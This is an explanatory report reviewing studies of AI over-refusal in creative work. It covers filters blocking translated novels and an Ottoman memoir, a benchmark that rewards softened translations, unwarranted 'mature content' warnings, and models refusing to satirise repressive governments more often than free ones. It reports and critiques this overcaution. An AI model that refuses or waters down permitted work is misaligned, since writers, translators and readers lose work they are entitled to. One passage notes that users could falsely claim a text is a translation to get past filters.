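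A user replying in Chinese reports similar trouble translating Japanese novels. The user says Gemini blocked passages suitable for readers of any age, such as a nervous child who can't sleep in a new home, two children huddled under one blanket, and someone eating a peach with a wet mouth. Gemini used to stop partway through such a passage and would finish it if asked, but now it withholds the whole translation, so the user can't see which part caused the block.

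Nobody appears to have published a count of how often filters wrongly block web-novel chapters, so user reports are the most direct evidence, though they are weak. Keyword matching is only a guess at the cause, since neither user can see how the filter works. The developer adds that Anthropic's Claude translated the novel without trouble, so the block depended on which system was used, but that doesn't show what caused it. If the developer kept resubmitting one chapter, the 20 blocks were a single error repeated. The filter may have been right to block the fire spirit. "Loli" is also a common label for sexualised drawings of girls, and a character who alternates between a child and an alluring adult is close to what child-safety rules are meant to catch, even setting aside differences in the laws on drawn images. The blanket and the peach are clearer errors, if the reply describes them fairly.

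Writers in familiar genres complain too. In *Violation of content usage guidelines*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says that ChatGPT's content restrictions made it almost impossible to write a bar shootout for a space western. Forum posts can show that a type of error occurs, but not which genres it affects most.

### A prisoner's memoir

Developers can adjust Gemini's filters for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content, according to *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025). The list does not include child sexual abuse, which Google's report on Gemini 1.5 names among seven kinds of harmful content. This suggests that child sexual abuse has a separate filter that developers cannot loosen. Tekgürler found signs of such a filter while translating an eighteenth-century memoir.

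Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject, completed the memoir in 1724. It describes his 11 years in Austrian captivity after he was taken prisoner in a war. Tekgürler had Gemini 1.5 Pro translate it into English one sentence at a time, using code adapted from one of Google's own examples. Gemini left 208 of the 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences untranslated. It translated 34 of those on a second attempt, which left 174, or 23% of the total. All 174 were flagged in at least one of the four categories. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but the results include only the 23% and 19% for a German version of the same book.

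Tekgürler tested the German version to find out whether the filter was reacting to the story or to a rarely seen language. The filter flagged a slightly larger share of the Ottoman Turkish sentences, but those sentences are longer. The full Ottoman text has 1,095 sentences and the German one 2,101, so an Ottoman sentence covers about twice as much of the story and has more chances to contain something alarming. Even a filter that treated both languages alike would probably flag a larger share of the Ottoman sentences. The flags also follow the plot; those for sexual content, for example, fall where Osman grows close to an Austrian noblewoman. Tekgürler concludes that the contents of the memoir caused the blocks, and the figures support this.

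Tekgürler found that an older version of Gemini left about a fifth of an Ottoman memoir of war and captivity untranslated. This doesn't show that Gemini treats Ottoman memoirs worse than European ones, because the study tested no European memoir. Someone could run a matched comparison, since many Europeans wrote about their own captivity under the Ottomans. A memoir is not a novel, but this one shares much of its material with adventure novels, including battles, beatings, disguises and love affairs.

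Only one sentence drew flags in all four categories. In it, a man beats Osman and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop, where he is put in shackles. The Ottoman word for workshop, *kerhâne*, means brothel in modern Turkish, and Tekgürler believes that this explains the flag for sexual content. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the model could infer the meaning from context even though the filter apparently could not. This is one of the best published examples of a filter error that seems to come from unfamiliarity with a text's language and period, although Tekgürler did not test this by replacing the word.

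In other blocks, the filter seems not to have distinguished describing harm, such as one's own beating, from doing it. In one sentence, Osman accuses a man of violating a young woman who now fears that she is pregnant. The filter labelled it sexually explicit, with a severity of 0.87 out of 1. In another, Austrian officers shoot some of their own soldiers for murdering Muslims, and the filter flagged the account as harassment and hate speech. It rated the severity as low (0.28 and 0.36), but its confidence in each label was above 60%, which was evidently enough for a block. The harassment label, alone or with others, appears in 130 of the 174 Ottoman cases.

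One passage, which describes a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms, stayed blocked even with the adjustable filters off. When Tekgürler changed her age to twenty, Gemini translated it. A company could reasonably want that block, even for a 300-year-old text. But Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says that she was sexually assaulted. If the same fixed filter stopped both, it cannot distinguish a sexualised description of a child from a child's report of abuse, which a police officer or doctor may urgently need to read. The same filter might explain the fire spirit in *Versatile Mage*, but nobody has tested that.

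Tekgürler also warns that these gaps are easy to miss. A translation program may move on to the next sentence after an error. In a web novel of several hundred chapters, a reader might never learn that a sentence was missing, and would blame the author for the hole in the plot.

### What a web-novel benchmark rewards

A translation that softens a sentence is harder to catch than a filter that deletes it, and the main benchmark for web-novel translation, *DITING* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), may even encourage softening. Professional translators and a student curated its 18,745 pairs of Chinese web-novel sentences and English translations. The pairs cover six difficulties, including idioms, ambiguous words and the pronouns that Chinese leaves out. Only 100 of them, about 0.5%, concern cultural safety, the benchmark's term for staying faithful to the original while respecting cultural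 and ethical norms.

Fantasy terms, another of the six difficulties, also matter for screening. For example, *jindan*, or "Golden Core", is a spiritual achievement that a translator should not turn into a metal ball. The same two characters can also mean a golden pill, so a clumsy translation could put a drug into a scene that had none. A filter that receives only the English could not detect the error.

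Zhang and colleagues tested 14 translation systems and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to score the results. For cultural safety, a translation can earn up to six points, two each for complying with rules, expressing "positive and healthy" values, and handling sensitive information properly. None of these criteria measures whether the English means what the Chinese means. On the last criterion, a system can earn full marks by leaving sensitive information out. It also gets full marks for refusing to translate a sensitive sentence and zero for refusing a safe one, so the scoring does penalise clearly mistaken refusals.

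In one worked example, a man swears at a woman and demands to know how long she has been pregnant. The English version tones the swearing down to "The hell are you still going on about this?" It scored two points out of six: one for softening the profanity, one for handling the material better than the original, and none for values because the tone was still offensive. A translation that kept the full force of the swearing would presumably have scored lower. But the character is being offensive, and making him politer misleads English readers about him.

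The results also suggest that this part of the benchmark measures something other than good translation. Here are six of the 14 systems:

| System | Idioms (out of 6) | Cultural safety (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 5.42 | 4.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.14 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o | 5.04 | 4.70 |
| Google Translate | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 3.82 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.76 | 4.62 |

Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, ranked first of 14 systems for idioms and eleventh for cultural safety. Llama 3 70B ranked twelfth for idioms and fourth for cultural safety. Across the 14 systems, scores for idioms and ambiguous words correlate at 0.95, so a system that is good at one is nearly always good at the other. Scores for idioms and cultural safety correlate at only 0.39.

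The ranking itself deserves little weight. Every average is a multiple of 0.02, which is consistent with each system translating 50 sentences per category. If so, first and fourth place for cultural safety are only six points apart out of a possible 300. The top-ranked system, DeepSeek-R1-70B, is also a smaller model related to the one that did the scoring.

*DITING* does not report how often the systems refused, so it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate for web novels. It does suggest a different risk. A company that trained a model to score well on cultural safety could end up with one that softens villains but rarely refuses, and the refusal rate would not reveal the problem.

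The benchmark offers some evidence that familiarity matters. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, averaged 3.96 points across the six categories, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 3.58. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exposure to the source culture can make up for a model's smaller size. But the scores measure comprehension of web novels, and a separate filter could still misjudge a scene that the model interprets correctly.

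### How filters treat familiar stories

Whether filters treat web novels unusually badly depends on how they treat ordinary Western fiction, which they did not handle very well, at least in 2023. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran real scripts from 81 popular television shows through OpenAI's moderation service. It flagged 69% of the scripts, mostly for violence. It flagged 71% of those rated TV-14, which American broadcasters consider unsuitable for children under 14, and half of those with the milder TV-PG rating.

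Nobody checked each flag against OpenAI's policy, so these are not false positive rates. At the time, ChatGPT left some flagged texts readable with an orange warning and hid others behind a red notice. The moderation service's yes-or-no verdict does not show which would have happened.

Mahomed and colleagues also had two models write scripts from plot summaries of 1,392 episodes. The service flagged 18.6% of the scripts by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those by GPT-4. One obvious reason these rates were lower than the rate for real scripts is that the generated scripts were shorter. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, whereas the prompt that produced the longest scripts in a pilot test averaged only 576. The models may also have left out the more violent parts. Either way, the flag rate for whole television scripts is a poor guide to the rate for web-novel chapters, which are usually much shorter.

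The differences between genres are more useful for judging claims about web novels. With the age rating and other genre labels held constant, GPT-3.5's scripts were about 12 percentage points more likely to be flagged for fantasy episodes, 17 points for crime and 25 points for animation. The animated shows in the sample included *The Simpsons*, *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, and their high scores were for harassment, so the animation figure has nothing to do with anime. Large gaps between genres can therefore appear within one country's television. A comparison of xianxia with Western romance would probably show a gap too, but it might reflect only a difference in the number of fights.

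That audit left four non-English shows out of the script comparison and used a moderation model that OpenAI replaced within weeks. A follow-up, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), covered more systems and, unlike the audit, estimated false positive rates. It used plot summaries of English-language films and television episodes released in the United States, and counted a summary as allowed if the film was rated PG-13 or below, or the episode TV-14 or below. This shortcut is sensible, since a Wikipedia summary is rarely more shocking than the film.

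On a collection made up mostly of these summaries, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of allowed texts, the open classifier Llama Guard 6%, and Claude, instructed to act as a moderator, 8%. On online comments and similar short texts, the rates were about 20%, 20% and 60%, respectively. Proebsting and colleagues caution that the summaries may have been easier to judge. Still, the difference is a reason not to apply error rates from social media directly to fiction, which much of the debate about biased filters tends to do. When the researchers read samples of the wrongly flagged or highest-scoring texts, violence, including shootings, action scenes and paranormal events, was the most common theme for four of the five systems. For the fifth, Llama Guard, they found no politics, religion, sex, hate, violence or identity bias to explain the flag in 34 of the 50 sampled errors.

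They then divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate. Llama Guard's ratio for texts about non-Christian religions was 2.35, meaning it wrongly flagged roughly 14% of the allowed texts on that subject. Non-Christian religion was also the only one of nine identity categories associated with more wrongful flags or higher scores on every system, after they accounted for the other categories and text length. That calculation included the online comments. The result for non-Christian religion is probably the most relevant to fiction from unfamiliar cultures, and it fits the complaint that filters misjudge such fiction.

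The highest ratio, however, was for men. OpenAI's service flagged allowed texts about men at five times its usual rate, and Claude flagged about a quarter of them. A likelier explanation than unfamiliarity with stories about men is that films known for being about men contain more shooting. The same could be true of films about religious minorities, many of which deal with war or persecution. Proebsting and colleagues did not match the texts by plot. Their non-Christian group also combines very different traditions, and 101 of its 469 texts come from an OpenAI test set, not from films or television.

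### Warnings instead of refusals

AI systems can also misjudge a work by adding a warning it does not deserve. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* found that the six chatbots mentioned in the previous section almost never refused to discuss books that Americans had tried to restrict. However, warnings such as "mature content" or "contains adult themes" appeared in 45% of their answers about restricted books and 33% of their answers about comparable unrestricted ones. All six gave warnings more often for restricted books, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

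Some of these warnings are accurate. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the restricted books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the others, and a parent who asks whether a book suits a 14-year-old wants to know that. The gap was largest, at 19 points, when the prompt asked the model to explain why people had challenged the book, a question that is hard to answer without words like "explicit".

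The researchers also argue that the models exaggerate. Answers about restricted books mentioned sexual content 87.5% of the time, compared with the estimated 65%. But the researchers found mentions by searching for keywords, so an answer assuring a parent that a book has no sexual content could count as a mention. That may also be why sexual content came up in 44.5% of answers about the unrestricted books, nearly all of which supposedly have none. The evidence for exaggeration is therefore weaker than the evidence for the gap in warnings.

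A model that has learned that danmei web novels are often explicit might attach a warning to a chaste one, but nobody seems to have tested this. All the restrictions in the study came from the United States, and the models only answered questions about books rather than writing, continuing or translating them.

### Is translating different from writing?

Suppose one person asks a chatbot to write a torture scene and another asks it to translate one from a published novel. There are good reasons to treat the requests differently, even though the resulting English may be almost identical.

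Older translation software translated any text regardless of content, according to *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, a post by the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world. The post reports that language models refuse to translate coverage of Islam and Indigenous peoples far more often than other news. It gives no figures, and such coverage may contain more violence and abuse, which could explain the difference. *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, also from the GDELT Project, describes a small test in which Google's PaLM, a predecessor of Gemini, refused 6 of 11 attempts to translate two paragraphs from a mainstream Chinese news story. Both posts are about news rather than fiction.

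The argument for leniency starts with the fact that a translator did not choose the content. If a chatbot refuses to write a beating, a novelist can write a different scene, but a translator who leaves the beating out misrepresents someone else's book. Tekgürler connects this to the distinction between using words and mentioning them. A man who shouts a slur uses it, while a journalist who quotes him mentions it. Tekgürler concedes that it is debatable whether translation counts as mention, but the two are similar. Courts and newspapers depend on translation, and a witness's account of an assault must sound as bad in English as in the original.

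Original writing still deserves protection. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, participants said that moderation kept them from their usual subjects. One said that a model would not write dark material because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". A web novelist whose hero dies in the first chapter could easily get the same response. Another comedian argued that filters are unnecessary because writers moderate themselves and won't use bad material. That argument is persuasive for comedians, but a system open to everyone also has users who want the bad material.

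That is also the main objection to a special rule for translation, because someone can falsely claim to be translating. They could write a forbidden text in Chinese, call it chapter 12 of a novel and ask for it in English. A model often can't check the claim, and Anthropic found that its own classifiers sometimes missed explicit sexual material in translation requests. Even if the claim is true, the text can be harmful, since instructions for a bomb work just as well in translation. Publication doesn't settle whether a text is acceptable either, because countries disagree about what may be published. China has prosecuted danmei authors for explicit fiction that would be legal in many other countries.

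Falsely claiming that a text is a translation helps a user only when the policy would let a model translate the material but not invent it, such as a villain's long and persuasive speech in favour of terrorism. The claim makes no difference to a duel if the policy already allows fictional duels, and it shouldn't help with sexualised depictions of children if the policy forbids them in any form. A company could reserve extra checks, such as looking for the passage in the published book, for cases where the claim would change the decision. That is easy for a web novel that anyone can read online, and much harder for an unpublished manuscript.

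The earlier formula for the blocking threshold, F / (F + M), shows how much difference a genuine translation might make. Suppose again that a miss (M) is 99 times as bad as a misfire (F) in new writing, which puts the threshold at 1%. In a translation, a miss may do less harm because the text already exists, and a misfire may do more because it damages a finished book. If M halves and F doubles, the threshold becomes:

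2 / (2 + 49.5) ≈ 3.9%

These numbers are invented, but they change in the right direction for most fiction. They would be wrong for the bomb instructions, where translation may create most of the danger, so M would hardly fall. If many people who say they are translating are lying, the numbers move back towards those for new writing.

However strict its filter is, a translation tool can visibly mark each place where it has omitted a sentence. An honest translator then knows exactly which lines to translate by hand, while someone lying about their purpose gains almost nothing from the marks.

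## Do models refuse more when a request concerns a non-Western culture?

Sometimes they do, but the clearest evidence is about politics. In March 2026, ten models together refused 34% of requests for limericks and protest flyers that criticised repressive governments, and 14% of the same requests about freer governments. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for ordinary fiction, such as the same family drama set in Lagos in one request and Leeds in another. Most other studies use survey questions, hateful posts or statements meant to provoke a refusal.

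### What survey questions show

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to speak as a devout grandmother in Algiers whose grandson has just told her he is gay. The chatbot might refuse because of the topic, or it might give her opinions that few women like her hold. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) used survey questions instead of fiction to look for both problems.

The researchers asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts told the model to imagine being Algerian, for example, some asked how an average Algerian would respond, and some mentioned no nationality. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their topics, such as domestic violence, religious tolerance and acceptance of gay people. They classed 47 as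 benign, such as how important family is, and the other 788 as moderate.

Instruction-tuned models, which have been fully trained to work as chatbots, refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. This gap of 11.5 percentage points is between topics, not cultures. All 16 countries are in one region and the study has no Western comparison group, so the same models might refuse just as often when asked what Texans think of gay people. The study counts any reply that doesn't choose a point on the scale as a refusal. A model that answers a question about its family by saying it is an AI would therefore count as refusing, which may be why the benign rate is so high.

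The excess varied a lot between models and was largest, at 37.6 points, in ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, had almost no excess and also gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions. The excess did not reliably rise or fall with model size. Developers can evidently avoid the problem, at least for questions like these.

Refusals increased as training went on. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after learning to imitate example answers, 18.6% after learning which of two answers people prefer, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose slightly after the first stage and then stayed level. The increase in refusals fits the earlier explanation that refusal training can make models refuse harmless requests, though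 the model also learns many other things in these stages.

### An answer behind the refusal

Zahraei and colleagues argue that models often refuse questions they could have answered fairly well. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Whenever a model refused, the researchers looked at the start of its reply and read off the probabilities it had given to the valid answers. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 4 these probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average answer is then

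(1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.4) = 3.0

If the average among people surveyed in that country was 3.3, the model was off by 0.3 on a scale that is 3 points long, and its accuracy score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

On the sensitive questions, the models' unspoken answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave freely. The unspoken answers scored higher in 19 of 23 models, and they also matched the spread of opinion better. Further experiments that altered the refusals support the view that refusing is a separate step that can block an answer the model has already formed.

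But the difference is small, with an average error of 0.85 points instead of 0.93 on a four-point scale. Neither score is impressive, since a program that always picked the middle of the scale would score at least 0.5, and 0.75 when the survey average was halfway between the middle and one end.

The refused and answered questions also tended to cover different topics, which may explain part of the gap. Models refused 42% of questions about gay and transgender people and did reasonably well on those they answered, whereas they answered questions about gender equality readily but did poorly on them. When the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, chosen with the help of three language models, they found no average gap in accuracy. They take this to mean that the effect is limited to the few topics that safety training targets. That is plausible, but the main result then depends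 on 29 questions.

The differences between countries also suggest that refusals don't come mainly from unfamiliarity with a culture. On the sensitive questions, models predicted Palestinian opinion best, with a score of 0.73, and Algerian opinion worst, with 0.53. Yet they refused most often for Palestine, at 35.2%. Palestine is a single case, but it is also the subject of a bitter political conflict, and that matters in other tests.

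Models refused sensitive questions more often when told to be a person from the country than when asked about the average person there. Writing a character is closer to the first, so novelists may meet more refusals. Prompting in Arabic may also give characters from different countries the same opinions. Models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

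### Insults and provocations

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful or offensive posts while keeping the meaning, much as an editor might ask a chatbot to soften an insult in a character's dialogue. They treat a refusal as an error because the task reduces harm. On English posts, refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These rates include replies that did the job but added a moral lecture.

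To see which targets were most affected, the researchers divided each category's share of the refused posts by its share of all the posts. The ratio was highest for nationality, at 1.63. If posts about nationality made up 10% of the collection, they would make up about 16% of the refusals. Religion came next at 1.49, followed by political ideology at 1.36, while gender and sex had a ratio of 0.81.

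Models refuse posts about nationality more often than posts about gender, but that doesn't mean they refuse posts about Nigerians more often than posts about Norwegians, because the category combines all nationalities. The refused posts also tended to be more toxic than average, and the ratios don't adjust for this. If posts about nationality are more toxic than posts about other groups, a model that reacted only to toxicity would produce the same pattern.

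In other languages, refusals were most common in Spanish, where Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the time, and least common in Chinese, where GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the time. Im and colleagues suspect that the models often fail to recognise abuse in Chinese. If they are right, unfamiliarity can make a model too lenient as well as too strict. However, each language had its own collection of posts, so refusal rates are hard to compare across languages.

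Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, used the same statements in every language. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 statements on politics, religion, sex, hate and other sensitive subjects, in 13 languages and from 12 countries. They counted outright refusals separately from evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified answers, which they call soft moderation. The combined rate was highest in Zulu, at 33.8% of replies, and lowest in Portuguese, at 22.4%. But German had the most outright refusals, at 13.3%.

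The Zulu figure may mean that models treat an unfamiliar language more cautiously, or simply that they didn't understand it. The researchers speculate that scarce training data makes models prefer to be "better safe than sorry". But their definition of soft moderation includes irrelevant replies and requests for clarification, which a model that didn't understand the Zulu would often produce. The definition also covers replies that disagree with a hateful statement, such as the claim that gay people are a burden on society, and few people would call that a misfire. The researchers picked the statements because they expected trouble, so we can infer little from the rates about everyday requests.

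The results by location also need careful interpretation. Requests sent through Russia were moderated in some form 33.0% of the time, compared with an average of 29.8%. Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran, where only one of the eight models tested online was available. Only three were available in Russia. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest overall rate of any model in the study, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. The mix of models could account for much of Russia's higher rate.

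Location did seem to affect some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave moderated replies to more than 50% of the statements about German politics when the request came from India, compared with about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This was among the most extreme cases in the study. Because the statements were about German politics, the result doesn't suggest that models moderate requests about non-Western countries more.

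### A monologue about Asian women

The comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* accidentally came closer to testing creative requests. The 20 participants used ChatGPT or Google's Bard in 2023. When one wrote a comic monologue about Asian women, the chatbot responded that it was committed to "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant then asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one.

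This is an anecdote about models their makers replaced long ago, and nobody recorded how often either request would have succeeded. The requests also differed in more than ethnicity. One was for a monologue *about* Asian women, which could mock them, and the other was for a monologue *from the perspective of* a white man, who would be speaking for himself. A developer who wanted to prevent jokes at the expense of minorities might have intended the difference. The comedians objected that such a rule also stops members of a minority from joking about their own lives. Another participant could not use the words "terrorist" or "white supremacy" and had to rephrase. The participant called this an extra hurdle for people of colour, who are more likely to need such words.

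In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested how GPT-3.5 responded to users who introduced themselves. They sent over 225,000 requests, most of them after a short biography. GPT-3.5 refused more often when the biography described an Asian-American user than a Black, White or Hispanic one, whether the user asked for restricted information or for left-wing or right-wing arguments.

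The biographies may explain part of the difference between ethnic groups. ChatGPT wrote five for each group, and the Asian-American and Hispanic ones always named the country the family came from, while the others might not. Refusal rates for restricted information also differed between two sets of biographies written for the *same* ethnic group, so some of the ethnic gap there could be chance. Stated politics had a clearer effect. GPT-3.5 refused right-wing requests 76% of the time with liberal biographies and 44% with conservative ones. It refused left-wing requests 68% of the time with conservative biographies and 40% with liberal ones. Support for an American football team also made a difference, and fans of the Los Angeles Chargers had consistently high refusal rates.

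Adding a note about the writer is therefore riskier than adding one about the genre. It might lead a model to treat a joke as affectionate, but in GPT-3.5 it could also trigger refusals unrelated to the joke.

### Limericks about governments

The 34% and 14% at the start of this section come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funded. It asked ten models from six companies, including one Meta model, to "write a limerick satirizing" a leader or institution, or to make a protest flyer criticising one.

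Only the target changed between requests, so this is close to a matched comparison. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws that punish criticism of the authorities, and they enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board used four targets in each place, such as the king and the government, and repeated every request five times. It wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. A poem that contained no criticism counted as a refusal, which is sensible because a satirist couldn't use it.

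The 34% is not a figure for satire alone. Flyers met more refusals than limericks, so the rate for limericks about repressive governments must be lower than 34%. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer governments | Refused, repressive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
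| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These rates come from the Board's text. Its separate figures for Taiwan imply different rates for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, probably because someone mixed up the labels.

The gap is too large to come from a few odd replies, but ten places is a small sample. The Oversight Board allowed for this and estimated that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by acceptances) were about 8.6 times as high for repressive governments, with a plausible range of about 3 to 27. The pooled rates give a ratio of only about 3 because they average in models that refuse everyone or no one, which hides part of the gap. The higher estimate accounts for the differences between models.

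The result also depends on the task. When the Board asked whether a government was doing a good job, or whether it deserved support or protest, models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups. They refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, again with little difference between the groups.

### Local law or unfamiliarity?

The Board chose its two groups by their laws, and some refusals mention those laws. Gemini 3 Pro refused one request, saying it could not produce material that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which are laws against insulting a monarch. It made every flyer requested about King Charles. Models refused requests about each of the five repressive governments at a higher rate than requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States. Japan is not a Western country, so the difference in this test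 was not simply between Western and non-Western countries.

However, a model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of the real cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". It then made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The legal explanation does not easily explain Taiwan's refusal rate, which was the fifth highest of the ten despite the country's strong protections for speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four free countries. The results for Turkey are also hard to explain this way. Turkey enforces laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer requested about its president.

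Image generators have shown a similar pattern. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, refused 72% of political prompts for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none. The prompts for each country were in its own language, so language may explain some of the gap. Still, Taiwan and Ukraine have little in common legally with China and Russia, but China's dispute with Taiwan and Russia's with Ukraine are among the most dangerous in the world.

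Unfamiliarity explains these results even less well. English-language news covers China's government constantly, yet models refused to criticise it far more often than they refused to criticise Chile's. Chinese companies should know Chinese culture best, but they make some of the strictest models on Chinese subjects. In the tests by Lipphardt and colleagues, the online version of DeepSeek refused or softened 47% of its replies to statements about China, while the other online models averaged 20%. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on another study in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. Domestic law is an obvious reason for a company based in China, but it doesn't explain why Llama, an American model, refused five times out of five to make a flyer about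 Xi Jinping for someone in Australia.

Perhaps the most likely explanation is that models learn to associate certain governments with danger, partly because of local law. Text about criticism of the Thai king often mentions prison, and text about Taiwan's president often mentions war. A model that has learned to avoid risky subjects might then refuse both requests, even without a rule about either country. This would also explain why Palestine had the most refusals in the survey study. Nobody has tested the idea directly. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that its researchers don't know the cause, and that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by companies rather than deliberate censorship.

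A better test would separate the explanations by including free countries that models know little about, such as Botswana and Uruguay. If requests to mock their presidents succeeded as often as requests to mock the British prime minister, unfamiliarity would be an unlikely cause of the refusals. The test could also add free places with contentious politics, like Taiwan, and repressive ones that are rarely in the news.

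There is a reasonable case for some caution, because someone who handed out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison, and a warning might help them. The case is much weaker for a limerick, and weaker still if the writer is in Brisbane. A model could write the limerick and mention the risk.

None of this shows that models avoid foreign settings in general. The studies above give no reason to expect a model to refuse a request for a love story set in Bangkok, since the request doesn't criticize the king. A regional satirist has more cause for concern, particularly one who writes about a government that jails its critics.

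### Refusals that bias tests throw away

The evidence is thin partly because many bias tests discard refusals before scoring. These tests measure whether a model's answers contain stereotypes or insults, and a reply such as "I can't assist with that" has no content to measure.

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model for 100 stories about Iranian families and 100 about Canadian ones. The model refuses 40 of the Iranian requests and 10 of the Canadian ones. Stereotypes appear in 6 of the 60 finished Iranian stories and 9 of the 90 Canadian ones. If the tester excludes the refusals, both groups have a rate of 10% and the model looks fair. If the tester counts the refusals as free of stereotypes, the rates become 6% and 9%, and the model appears to treat Iranians better, although it refused requests about them four times as often.

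In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found both effects in real tests. They gave three small open models questions about Americans and North Koreans with past or present mental health problems. The first set covered everyday situations, such as renting a room to the person or working with them. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set, which asked what action to take in matters like housing assistance, it refused 58 requests about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused nothing.

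The researchers then put the refusals back and ran seven common tools for detecting bias, including word lists, a toxicity classifier and language models acting as judges. None identified the gap. For most of the tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones, adding the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because the software had split "can't" in two and the list contained "can".

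Word lists and automated judges check one reply at a time, and a polite refusal is not offensive in itself, so even better versions of these tools would miss the unfairness. It appears only when someone compares how often each group is refused. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias in completed answers.

Their own result is narrow because it comes from one small model. Economic sanctions or other legal concerns might also lead a model to refuse more requests about North Korea in particular. The scenarios combined nationality with mental illness, so they can't show how the model would respond to a request for a thriller with a North Korean character.

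Refusals are hard to count accurately. When the researchers' software searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, it missed 20 of the North Korean refusals, which used a curly one. In the second set of questions, that mistake alone would have reduced the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation and sometimes never stated the refusal. The automatic judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the reply. One of the models tested was also more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English, and often refused harmless questions on the subject. A tester who relied on that judge could have concluded that Farsi speakers faced fewer refusals than English speakers, even though they faced more.

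Hedged answers need to be counted separately from refusals. In the first question set of *Refusal Is Not Scored*, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Someone who counted only disclaimers would have concluded that the models were more cautious about Americans.

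## Are anime and other drawn art mistaken for sexual content?

Image filters do mistake some art for pornography, but it is unclear whether they misjudge anime more often than other styles. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three filters on contemporary artworks showing nudity, and the filters flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them. However, about two thirds of the works were photographs or looked like photographs, and the study had no separate category for anime. Another 2024 study found the opposite mistake, with filters often letting painted nudity through.

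### How a filter judges a picture

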